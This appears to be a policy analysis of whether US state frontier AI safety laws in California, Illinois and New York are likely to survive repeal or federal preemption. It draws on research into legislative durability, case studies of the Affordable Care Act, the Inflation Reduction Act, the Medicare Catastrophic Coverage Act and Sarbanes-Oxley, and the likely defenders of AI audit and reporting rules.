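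Ragusa's 2010 results fit this explanation. The risk that Congress would repeal a law was 25% lower under divided government, when neither party controls both Congress and the presidency, and 20% lower if the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber. But in the later work with Birkhead, one party's control of the whole government only weakly predicted repeal. With that control, the majority still has to agree on what to do next.

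The state AI laws have fewer of these protections in their own states, where a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature are enough for repeal. Democrats control all three state governments, so the laws depend on one party's continued support. Bills are harder to pass in Congress, which protects the state laws from preemption as long as enough senators object, but also makes a federal safety law harder to enact.

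### Does compromise make a law more or less durable?

Evidence on whether laws passed under divided government last longer looks contradictory. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate both affected how likely Congress was to amend a law. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, but only when he followed them for long enough.

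Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied amendment, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, whereas Ragusa studied formal repeal and counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one of its provisions. So a compromise law could easily be prone to amendment but resistant to repeal.

If one party wants AI developers to have an audit every year and the other wants no audits, they might settle on one every three years. Neither is satisfied, so each will try to change the interval when it gains seats, but both have accepted that some audits should happen. If the first party instead controls the whole government and requires annual audits over the other's objections, it has no reason to amend its own law while it stays in power. When the other party takes over, perhaps a decade later, it may try to abolish audits altogether.

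This would explain why Ragusa found an advantage for divided government only over long periods. Compromise laws would attract amendments early, while laws imposed by one party would be most at risk later. But this is an inference that neither study tested. The studies also used different samples and statistical models, and the outcomes they measured overlap. For example, dropping the audit requirement from Illinois's SB 315 would both amend the act and repeal a provision.

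### Does a bipartisan vote protect a law?

Ragusa and Birkhead's book contains the most direct evidence that bipartisan passage helps laws survive. As Patashnik describes the finding, a law that the whole majority party supported is more likely to be repealed than one that half of each party supported, whatever the total vote. In a 100-seat chamber split 60 to 40, for example, a bill could pass by 60 votes to 40 with only the majority party's support, or with 40 votes from the majority and 20 from the minority. On this evidence, the law passed with votes from both parties would be less likely to be repealed. This is probably because a party that opposed a law from the start has a strong incentive to stay angry about it and can organise its members against it.

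The evidence on amendment is less encouraging. In a project report on the grants database Grantome, Shipan reports that laws went longer without amendment when they were less divisive, less complex, and passed under unified government with the two chambers ideologically close. The project also examined bipartisan agreement, but Shipan does not list it among these features. Maltzman's report on the same project, also on Grantome, repeats that laws passed under divided government are amended sooner.

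Shipan's result is about how much disagreement a law provoked, while Ragusa and Birkhead's is about which party the votes came from. These are different, because a bill can pass with votes from both parties after a bitter fight that splits each of them, or along party lines when the minority objects only mildly.

Subject matter complicates both results. Many laws are so routine that nobody asks for a recorded vote. Clinton and Lapinski (2008) found in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994* that only 11.9% of bills that became law had a recorded vote in the House. A law that names a post office will probably have support from both parties and still be in force in 50 years, but it lasts because nobody has a reason to oppose it, not because both parties supported it.

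Restricting the comparison to important laws helps, but even those usually have support from both parties. From 1973 to 2016, an average of 66% of the minority party's House members voted for landmark laws. Between 1985 and 2016, majority parties in Congress set 254 legislative priorities. They got most of what they wanted over the objections of most of the other party and all its top leaders in only ten cases. These included the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 health insurance law, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Laws like these were ambitious and divisive in substance, so they would probably have drawn attacks even if a few more members of the minority had voted for them.

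Ragusa and Birkhead held the size of the vote constant, which removes only part of this problem. Two bills can pass by the same margin and still differ in how much they cost, whom they affect and how strongly people feel about them. No one has found a counterpart to the close referendum in which chance decides whether otherwise similar laws get votes from both parties. Freitas-Groff's data didn't include cross-party support, but he said he would be surprised if it changed the long-run effects he measured. A bipartisan vote probably reduces the risk of repeal, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

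A law's fate can differ greatly from what the vote that passed it would suggest. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the three most prominent drives to repeal domestic laws since 1900. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded completely. Prohibition had begun without a party divide and had the backing of 32 states with their own bans on alcohol, but the country repealed it in 1933, 14 years after ratification. Most House Democrats voted for the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states forbid contracts that make workers join or pay a union. Democratic platforms then called for its full or partial repeal nine times between 1948 and 1980, without success. The ACA passed on a party-line vote and survived the Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017, although Congress cut its penalty for going without insurance to zero.

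Three cases can't establish a rate, and Mayhew and Yan chose these because opponents had fought the laws so hard. But the cases do rule out a simple guarantee that laws passed with bipartisan support will last. So does the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which expanded older people's health coverage. It passed with large majorities from both parties, and President Reagan signed it in 1988, but Congress repealed it the next year, as Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* recounts.

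How legislators reach agreement may matter more to a law's survival than how many vote for it. *The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016) traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The provisions that lasted longest had usually gone through lengthy debate and several committees, and Congress had voted on them before the rush at the end of a session. Whyman argues that durable laws come from varied information and real compromise, both of which can expose problems before a law takes effect. Congress may handle difficult subjects differently from easy ones, so this doesn't prove that more debate would make any given law last. Durable provisions also tended to come after Congress had gained experience in a policy area, an advantage the first frontier AI laws couldn't have had.

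The lopsided vote for SB 53 also offers limited protection against federal preemption. Ragusa and Birkhead's evidence is about Congress repealing its own laws, where a party that had supported a law would have to reverse its position. A Republican in the California Assembly who voted for SB 53 did not commit Republicans in the US Senate to supporting it. If Congress preempts the state laws, most of the people voting will never have voted on them before.

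## Did earlier laws survive because someone defended them?

Organised defenders have helped some American laws survive hostile majorities, but a group that benefits from a law won't always fight for it, and may lose if it does. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) mostly survived the 2017 repeal drive. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lost many of its clean-energy tax credits after three years, although much of the investment they encouraged had gone to Republican districts. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act lasted less than 18 months because many of the people it insured turned against it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the closest of these laws to an AI audit mandate, still requires large listed companies to pay outside auditors to check their financial controls.

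### Did gaining insurance make people like the Affordable Care Act?

The ACA expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and subsidised private insurance for people who earned somewhat more. It also stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. The richest households and many health companies paid new taxes and fees, and people who went without insurance owed a penalty unless they were exempt. About 20 million fewer Americans lacked insurance in 2016 than in 2010, according to *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019).

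If benefits create defenders, those people should have come to support the law. Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler tested this with a panel study, interviewing 1,200 adults in autumn 2010 and returning to the same people every two years. This let them see whether people's opinions changed. If an ordinary survey found that people with new insurance liked the law more than others did, they might have liked it more from the start.

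By 2014, people who had gained insurance credited the law for it. Their odds of reporting a larger effect on their access to care were 2.7 times those of people who had been insured all along. Yet *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* found that gaining insurance had no significant effect on their opinion of the law as a whole. Republicans and people who distrusted the government remained less favourable even when they had benefited. The best predictor of growing support was a belief that the law was good for the country, regardless of its effect on the respondent. People who lost their insurance, or never got any, became slightly less favourable.

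This is a problem for the constituency claim, because the ACA's benefits were large and many recipients knew where they came from. The law's design may have been part of the trouble. Oberlander and Weaver (2015) argued in *Unraveling from Within* that some of its feedback was self-undermining. The law worked through many separate programmes, and some of its help reached people as tax credits for private insurance, which are easy to overlook.

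### What changed when repeal became possible

House Republicans voted more than 50 times to end the ACA in its early years, but President Barack Obama could veto anything they passed. After the 2016 elections, Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2022) compared the panel's answers in autumn 2018 with those from the four earlier rounds. On a nine-point scale where 5 is neutral, a strong Republican's predicted support for the law rose from about 3 to about 4, while a strong Democrat's stayed near 6. Support also rose sharply among people earning less than $35,000 a year and among those who said the law had done nothing for their own access to care.

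Mettler and her co-authors suggest that the threat of repeal made people notice the law and fear losing what it gave them. Strong Democrats also gave health care more weight in their 2018 voting decisions than before, and strong Republicans gave it less, so the repeal drive seems to have energised supporters and quietened opponents.

The study can't isolate the effect of the fear of repeal, because its only measure of the threat is the year 2018. Mettler and colleagues found that opinions on Social Security spending and immigration had not shifted in the same way, so a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation. But the ACA had also changed by then. Congress had voted to end the penalty for going without insurance, which was the least popular part of the law, and Republicans were now running the programme. Either change could have made Republicans view the law more favourably, even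 without any fear of repeal.

The 2018 interviews also took place more than a year after the decisive Senate votes, so they can't show that public opinion saved the law. Polls by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, are better evidence of when opinion changed. Opponents had outnumbered supporters throughout Obama's presidency. Supporters moved ahead in January 2017, and in June their share passed 50% for the first time. Some of the change seems to have lasted. *Affordable Care Act Moving to New Stage of Public Acceptance* (Jacobs, Mettler and Zhu, 2019) found that supporters were more politically active than opponents and more likely to consider the law when they voted.

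A threat to an AI safety law might not produce the same reaction. Mettler and colleagues see the ACA as unusual because it met a basic need and stayed in the headlines for years. Organised interests more often weaken a regulation while officials are working out the technical details, without the public noticing.

### Who fought the repeal

Doctors, hospitals, insurers and employers had blocked earlier attempts at health reform, so the Democrats who wrote the ACA gave them reasons to accept it. Insurers would get more customers, and doctors and hospitals more patients who could pay. American hospitals have to treat emergency patients whether or not they can pay, and the Medicaid expansion cut the cost of unpaid care by about $6.2 billion in the states that adopted it. A study commissioned by two hospital associations estimated that repeal would cost their members at least $165 billion in revenue.

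*Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017* (Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues, 2018) counts 95 letters, pieces of testimony and public statements from seven national groups during the 2017 fight over repealing the ACA. The doctors' association and the two hospital associations produced 58 of them, the insurers' association 12, and a small-business group that favoured the ACA 11. The two business lobbies that opposed the law, the Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, produced only 14 between them.

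Some of these groups had changed their positions since 2010. The American Medical Association was divided over the law when it passed but defended it consistently in 2017. The insurers' association began 2017 treating the end of the penalty as inevitable, but later fought to keep it. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the law vigorously until 2014, when its president suggested that the ACA was here to stay. Feedback theory predicts such changes among groups that have adjusted to a law. But the count measures activity, not influence, and it includes a joint letter once for every group that signed. Hoornbeek and colleagues did not try to estimate whether this activity changed any votes in Congress.

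State officials were probably harder for Republican senators to ignore. By 2017, 16 states with Republican governors had expanded Medicaid, and those states had 21 Republican senators. Governors such as John Kasich of Ohio and Brian Sandoval of Nevada defended the expansion, which brought federal money into their states' budgets. The national association of state Medicaid directors also opposed a plan to cap federal payments to the programme.

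The Senate rejected three repeal bills in late July 2017 (vote counts from I.M. Matters, 2017, a magazine for physicians). The first, which would have ended the Medicaid expansion and also cut the older parts of Medicaid, lost 43 to 57. The second, which would have repealed the law's main coverage provisions without replacing them, lost 45 to 55. The third, known as "skinny repeal", mainly targeted the requirements to buy or offer insurance and left the Medicaid expansion alone. It lost by only 49 to 51.

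Béland and colleagues looked at whether the Medicaid expansion influenced these votes. Republican senators from states that had expanded Medicaid were less likely to support the second bill, but the evidence is weak because there were only 52 Republicans. The researchers found no clear effect on the other two votes. Party leaders had offered senators from Ohio and West Virginia extra money to treat opioid addiction, and both senators then supported the first bill. Some conservatives voted against that bill because they thought it kept too much of the ACA.

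Senator John McCain cast the deciding vote against skinny repeal. His state, Arizona, had expanded Medicaid, but days earlier he had voted for the first bill, which would have cut the programme far more deeply. His complaints were mostly about the rushed process, and Béland and colleagues conclude that policy feedback does not explain his vote. The ACA's defenders probably helped to defeat the broader bills, but skinny repeal, the narrowest, failed largely because of McCain's own judgement.

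Republicans also lacked a replacement. The core of the ACA resembled a Massachusetts law that a Republican governor had signed and a plan from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That made it hard to design a conservative alternative that kept the popular parts. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills, projected that the House plan would leave 23 million more people without insurance by 2026.

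The ACA did lose some provisions. In December 2017 Congress used a tax bill to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, and the savings of more than $300 billion went towards tax cuts. From 2027, the 2025 budget law requires many adults in the ACA's Medicaid expansion to document 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. The Congressional Budget Office expected the whole budget law to leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. The repeal drive faded after 2017, but Mayhew and Yan describe the fight over the ACA as unfinished in 2025.

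### The Inflation Reduction Act: money in the right districts

Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. It gave tax credits to companies that generated clean power or manufactured equipment such as batteries, and to people who bought electric cars or heat pumps. Taxpayers in general paid for the credits. Republican districts received much of the new factory investment, so the law looked like a good test of whether legislators will protect a rival party's policy when it benefits their own voters.

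Ragusa thought that some legislators would defend the law to help their own re-election. He forecast that it had a good chance of surviving, partly because companies with billions of dollars at stake had lobbying power and Republicans were divided over industrial subsidies. He also pointed to a letter in which 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely". Companies in their districts received substantial subsidies.

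The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 treated the credits very differently from one another.

| Tax credit | What Congress did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels, insulation and heat pumps | Ended it after 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power plants | Limited it to projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
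| Clean hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction forward by five years, to the end of 2027 |
| Manufacture of clean-energy components | Kept it for most components, but ended it for wind parts after 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects | Kept the full credit for construction that begins by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Carbon capture | Kept it and raised the rate for some uses |
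| Clean fuels | Extended it by two years, to the end of 2029 |

Car buyers and homeowners lost their tax credits soonest. There were many of them, but each stood to lose only a single discount, and most had no organisation to fight for it. Wind and solar companies were well organised and still lost, partly because President Trump had made opposing wind power a personal cause. The credits that did best had supporters among groups that Republicans usually listen to. For example, the clean fuel credit benefits farm states, and the carbon capture credit benefits oil companies.

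The House Republicans who wanted restraint had little effect on the final vote. The bill passed the House 218 to 214, so a few of them could have stopped it. Only two Republicans voted against it, Thomas Massie over the deficit and Brian Fitzpatrick mainly over Medicaid. Signing a letter is much less risky for a legislator than voting against the party's most important bill of the year, which also extended the 2017 tax cuts.

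The constituency for the credits couldn't save them, but it was strong enough to change the timetable. Republican senators Joni Ernst, Chuck Grassley and Lisa Murkowski pressed for easier terms for wind and solar, and the final text gave developers a year to begin construction. Senators also dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

Ragusa's forecast was partly right, since Congress did not repeal the whole law. The forecast also covered the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and was much more accurate about that law. The 2025 law raised the tax credit for those factories from 25% to 35%. Like the law that Congress partly repealed, the CHIPS Act sent money to Republican areas and had powerful companies behind it. But 17 Republican senators had voted for the CHIPS Act, and many Republicans regard chip factories as a matter of national security.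 Local money seems to have protected laws best where the party had no strong objection to the policy itself.

### How older people turned against their own insurance

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected older people from very large medical bills. It removed the limit on the number of hospital days Medicare covered, capped what patients paid for doctors, and provided for help with the cost of prescription drugs. According to Econlib, it passed the House by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11. AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, supported it.

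President Reagan had insisted that people on Medicare pay for the new benefits themselves. Everyone in the programme paid a small monthly premium, and roughly the richest 40% also owed an income tax surcharge of up to $800 each in 1989. Many of those who owed the most already had similar insurance from a former employer or a private policy, so they would be paying a new tax for protection they didn't need.

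The timing made this worse, because the surcharge applied to income from 1989, while the cap on doctors' bills would not start until 1990 and the main drug benefit until 1991. Campaign groups sent alarming letters about the tax, and many people who would have owed little or nothing came to believe they would owe the full $800. In 1989 a crowd of angry older voters in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of the House tax committee, and a television crew filmed him fleeing on foot. Congress repealed the main parts of the law later that year.

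Econlib explains the repeal by the law's unusual mix of concentrated costs and scattered benefits. That is fair, but the payers were also exceptionally well organised. The same older voters who had defended Social Security in the early 1980s now had a reason to oppose the law. AARP's endorsement wrongly reassured legislators, because its leaders had not persuaded their own members.

Congress kept several of the act's Medicaid expansions. States still had to pay Medicare premiums for poor older people, cover more pregnant women and infants, and let the husband or wife of a nursing home resident keep some of the couple's income and savings. The people who benefited from these rules had much less political power than those who paid the surcharge, but the rules had no angry opponents because the money came from general state and federal revenue.

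### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit industry

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The vote was 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess the controls that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, and an outside auditor to check those controls. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The board gets most of its budget from fees on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on annual funding from Congress.

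Investors were meant to benefit, but they were as scattered as the public that an AI safety law protects. Listed companies paid, and the cost was much higher than officials had expected. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, estimated that the managers' assessment would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, before auditors' fees. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including auditors' fees. The 217 companies surveyed had average revenue of about $5 billion, so the typical listed company paid much less, but many small ones found the cost heavy for their size.

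The accounting profession lobbied against parts of the act in 2002, especially the plan for an independent board. Once the act was law, section 404 brought audit firms a large new source of income. When members of Congress tried to exempt small companies from the outside audit, the firms' trade group, the Center for Audit Quality, defended the requirement, as did pension funds and other large investors. The law turned some of its former opponents into defenders, but only of the part that brought them income, and they had less reason to protect the PCAOB, which inspects and fines them.

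Large companies complained too, but most had already paid to build their control systems. Business groups generally campaigned for cheaper audits and for exemptions, and few made full repeal a priority. They got much of what they wanted. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the greatest risks. The SEC repeatedly postponed the outside audit for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and the Dodd-Frank Act made that exemption permanent in 2010. Two years later Congress excused most newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion from the audit for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with revenue below $100 million.

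Auditors and investors opposed the 2010 exemption and lost. But the audit requirement still covers the companies that account for most of the stock market's value, which are also the audit firms' most profitable clients. Legislators readily sympathised with small companies that had to pay for expensive audits, but few wanted to argue that a giant like Enron should have had less scrutiny.

The PCAOB itself has come closer to being abolished. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that its members had too much protection from removal, but struck down only that protection and left the rest of the act in force. In May 2025 the House passed a version of the budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The board survived that summer because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision would need 60 votes, and senators dropped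 it.

An AI audit mandate would start with a much smaller audit industry to defend it. Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors thousands of clients, while the Illinois law will apply to a handful of developers. The AI laws' heavier duties also begin at $500 million in revenue, so there are no small companies left to exempt, and developers who want relief would have to ask for weaker rules for themselves.

### Which features separated survival from loss?

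| Law | Who gained | Who paid | Who mobilised | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Newly insured people, hospitals, insurers | High earners, health companies, some people without insurance | Doctors, hospitals, insurers and governors, mostly against repeal | Most of the law, but no penalty and tighter Medicaid rules |
| Inflation Reduction Act (energy credits) | Energy companies, manufacturers, buyers of cars and home equipment | Taxpayers in general | Energy companies and some Republicans, for smaller cuts | Credits for nuclear, geothermal, storage, carbon capture and most manufacturing |
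| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | People on Medicare without other cover | People on Medicare, especially the better-off | Better-off older people, for repeal | Medicaid rules for poorer people |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Investors, auditors | Listed companies | Auditors and investors for the audits, smaller companies for exemptions | Audits of larger companies, and the PCAOB |

The votes that passed these laws don't explain what happened to them. Sarbanes-Oxley and the Medicare act both had huge majorities from both parties, but Congress repealed most of the Medicare act within two years and kept Sarbanes-Oxley. The ACA and the Inflation Reduction Act both became law without Republican votes, yet the ACA has kept far more of its main provisions.

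Comparing parts of a single law is more informative than comparing different laws, because the parts faced the same Congress and president. Republicans spared the energy credits that their allies wanted and cut those that mattered mainly to Democrats' allies. In 2017 Congress kept the Medicaid expansion, which had support from Republican governors, and eliminated the penalty for going uninsured, which insurers and hospitals wanted but most voters disliked. Defenders seem to have helped most when the law's opponents needed their support.

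Timing also seems to matter. By 2017, hospitals had several years of income from newly insured patients to protect, and large companies had paid for their control systems before the main fights over section 404. In 1989, older people already faced the surcharge, or believed they did, but had received few of the benefits. Repeal is easier when people are angry about the costs and have not yet received most of the benefits.

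Whether a cut passes can depend as much on the bill that contains it as on the people resisting it. Congress ended the ACA penalty in a tax cut, and reduced both the energy credits and Medicaid in the 2025 budget law. Using these larger bills let party leaders offer reluctant members something else they wanted. Such budget bills also need only a simple majority in the Senate. But the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which gives regulations some protection that subsidies lack.

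Four cases can't show how often any of this happens. The laws make a useful contrast because their outcomes are known, but a different four might suggest other lessons. They also aren't fully independent, since the 2025 budget bill threatened three of them at once. Only Sarbanes-Oxley consists mainly of duties on companies, so most of the evidence about defenders comes from laws that provide money or insurance. All four provoked a serious fight, so they offer little evidence about laws that nobody attacks.

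## Who gains from AI safety laws, and will they defend them?

Most of the visible support for state AI safety laws has come from large developers and advocacy groups. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that did the most to support Illinois's law, would accept a federal law in place of the state ones. Outside auditors may come to depend on Illinois's audit requirement for income, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Opponents of state regulation already have money and organisations, and they spent heavily in the 2026 elections with mixed results.

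### Auditors and evaluators

Accounting firms came to defend section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because repealing its audit requirement would cost them fees. Illinois's SB 315 could give AI auditors the same reason to defend it. But developers do not have to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, so nobody has yet earned a fee under the law, and an AI audit lobby is only a prediction.

Opponents of SB 315 argued that there was no audit profession to hire. The trade association NetChoice said in its testimony against the bill, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that frontier AI safety had no licensing system or recognised certification. The bill required auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and NetChoice said none existed. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour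 from becoming an auditor, according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Legislators then amended the bill to specify who may carry out an audit and what it should include.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the missing standards and expertise. If that happens, Illinois will have created a group of firms that get part of their business from the law, but there would be few of them. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year for an audit (both figures are invented), the market would be worth $20 million a year, and auditors could spend only a small part of that on lobbying.

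A small industry can still organise, since ten firms can agree on a position far more easily than ten million voters. But auditors would have very few clients, and an auditor that campaigned for tougher rules might annoy the only companies able to hire it.

Requiring outsiders to test the models would create more work for evaluators than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its own framework and the law. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would also require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of frontier models at least every 120 days (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). With ten developers, that would mean at least 30 evaluations a year on top of ten compliance reviews. The provision is not yet law. It is part of an economic development bill, but the House version leaves it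 out, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

Auditors need someone to require audits, but it doesn't have to be Illinois. Anthropic drafted a federal bill in 2026 that would override state audit rules and replace them with assessments by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An audit firm could therefore keep all its clients even if the Illinois requirement were overridden. This gives auditors good reason to oppose a repeal that replaces the requirement with nothing, but much less reason to oppose a federal replacement that preserves their work.

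### Who uses an incident report?

An incident reporting rule creates very little paid work for outsiders. It mainly produces information, so its natural defenders are those who use the reports.

State agencies are the first to use the information that these laws produce. If the laws were repealed, agencies would lose facts that they can't easily get elsewhere, and New York's new AI office would lose much of its purpose. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency has already taken part in the politics of its state's law, SB 315. Schweikert lists it among those who recommended or requested changes to the bill, along with Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. But state agencies answer to a governor. They can warn legislators about what would be lost in a repeal, but they can hardly campaign against a governor who wants one.

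California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. A legislator who had seen evidence of a near-disaster would have a strong reason to defend the rule. But the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. A summary might show that developers reported four incidents, but not whether one company was responsible for all of them.

Public reporting has helped create defenders for laws in other fields. Congress set up the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each named site. Residents can look up nearby plants, and environmental groups have used the data to rank polluters. When the agency let more sites file a less detailed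 form in 2006, environmental groups and a dozen states fought the change, and Congress reversed it in 2009.

AI incident reports have no public audience. There are good reasons to keep some confidential, since a detailed account of how a model evaded its controls could help someone repeat it, and companies may be more candid in private. People still worry about AI despite this confidentiality, because developers disclose some failures and journalists report others. But people who learn about an incident from the news have no particular reason to value a reporting rule whose results they never see.

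Insurers know how to lobby state governments, but they would probably lose too little from repeal to make defending AI safety laws a priority. They need to know how often accidents happen and how much damage they do. Anonymised summaries would help them estimate the overall frequency of incidents, but not tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers can also ask customers for private information before selling them a policy, which the public cannot do. None of the three state laws requires developers to buy insurance, and New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations, so the laws themselves create few new claims to insure.

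### Safety staff and whistleblowers

The laws also give the companies' employees work and some authority. Employees have to write the framework, prepare the transparency reports and decide whether an incident must be reported to the state. An employee who wants more time for safety testing can tell a manager that the attorney general can enforce the company's published promise. Repeal would take away that argument, but it might eliminate few jobs, since leading developers already had safety teams and many of their customers would still ask about testing.

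Compliance staff are badly placed to lobby on their own account because they work for the companies that the laws regulate. An employer that wanted to weaken a law would be unlikely to let them defend it publicly. They can still influence the employer from within. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million in 2026 to a political network that opposes state AI rules, and planned to give the same again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he withdrew the second gift after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Those employees were not necessarily compliance staff, but the episode shows that workers with scarce skills can sometimes change how a company's leaders spend their money.

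Whistleblower protection is valuable to the few employees who need it, and most will never know whether they would have. Employees thinking of reporting a concern have good reason to keep quiet, so the people the law protects are hard to organize into a public campaign. Former employees and advocacy groups would have to speak for them.

These protections may nevertheless be safer than the audits, because few politicians want to argue publicly for punishing an employee who reported a danger. Illinois also put part of them in its general whistleblower statute, so repealing the AI act would not automatically remove that part. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company's federal draft would leave states free to legislate on whistleblowers.

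### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic support the Illinois law?

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315, while much of the rest of the industry opposed it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that the bill's audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also objected, as did the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Apple. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, complained that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors", according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews.

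One explanation is that the law asks for little that the two companies weren't already doing. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said the law's requirements mirror testing that leading developers carry out voluntarily. A company with a published framework and a safety team can comply cheaply. That explains why Anthropic would tolerate the law, but not why it would work to get it passed, since it could have gone on testing without it.

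A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that a large company may want its existing practices written into law because it then avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. Fernandez made a similar point in friendlier terms when he called the law a baseline for every leading developer. Safety testing takes money and time, and a company that does it voluntarily is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to do it too.

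Uniform rules also appeal to developers, since a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather run one compliance system than fifty. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Illinois legislators estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. Repeal in one of them would save a developer almost nothing if it still had to comply in the other two.

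The Illinois law also protects developers from local rules because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, it reserves AI regulation to the state. If developers helped repeal it, cities and counties could regulate them instead.

Critics suspect that the two companies wanted to burden smaller rivals. NetChoice argued that compliance costs hurt startups more than large incumbents. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told legislators that audits would be expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. But the audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and any company that size can afford a lawyer. Kudon's better point was that $500 million is "not that much money" in an industry growing this fast, so the threshold will cover more companies over time, though they will still be large by ordinary standards. An economist interviewed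 by Wei and colleagues dismissed the idea that regulation is a barrier to entry when a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

OpenAI's response to the Massachusetts proposal helps to distinguish between these explanations. It opposed the proposal's frequent outside evaluations and asked states to follow Illinois instead. If OpenAI mainly wanted expensive rules that its rivals would struggle to meet, the evaluations should have appealed to it. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy team, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. Its position fits a preference for cheap, familiar and uniform duties much better than a plan to burden rivals.

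Anthropic's support is harder to explain. It called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that this put it at odds with both companies. A wish for uniform rules can't explain this support, because the proposal departs from the shared template. Anthropic may expect to pass outside evaluations more easily than its competitors, or to gain customers and recruits from its reputation for caution. It may also believe what its leaders say about the danger. Any of these motives would lead to the same testimony, so we can't infer the motive from the testimony.

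TechNet's objection is easier to explain. A trade group speaks for many companies, most of which gain nothing from a standard built around the practices of two. It can also make arguments that a member would rather not make under its own name. Wei and colleagues also heard that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that some companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

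### Would the two companies defend the state laws?

OpenAI and Anthropic helped pass SB 315, but their reasons for doing so don't commit them to keeping it. A single federal standard would be more uniform than three similar state laws. Niedermeyer told the Illinois senators that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, and Brockman has paid for a campaign to elect members of Congress who want one national approach.

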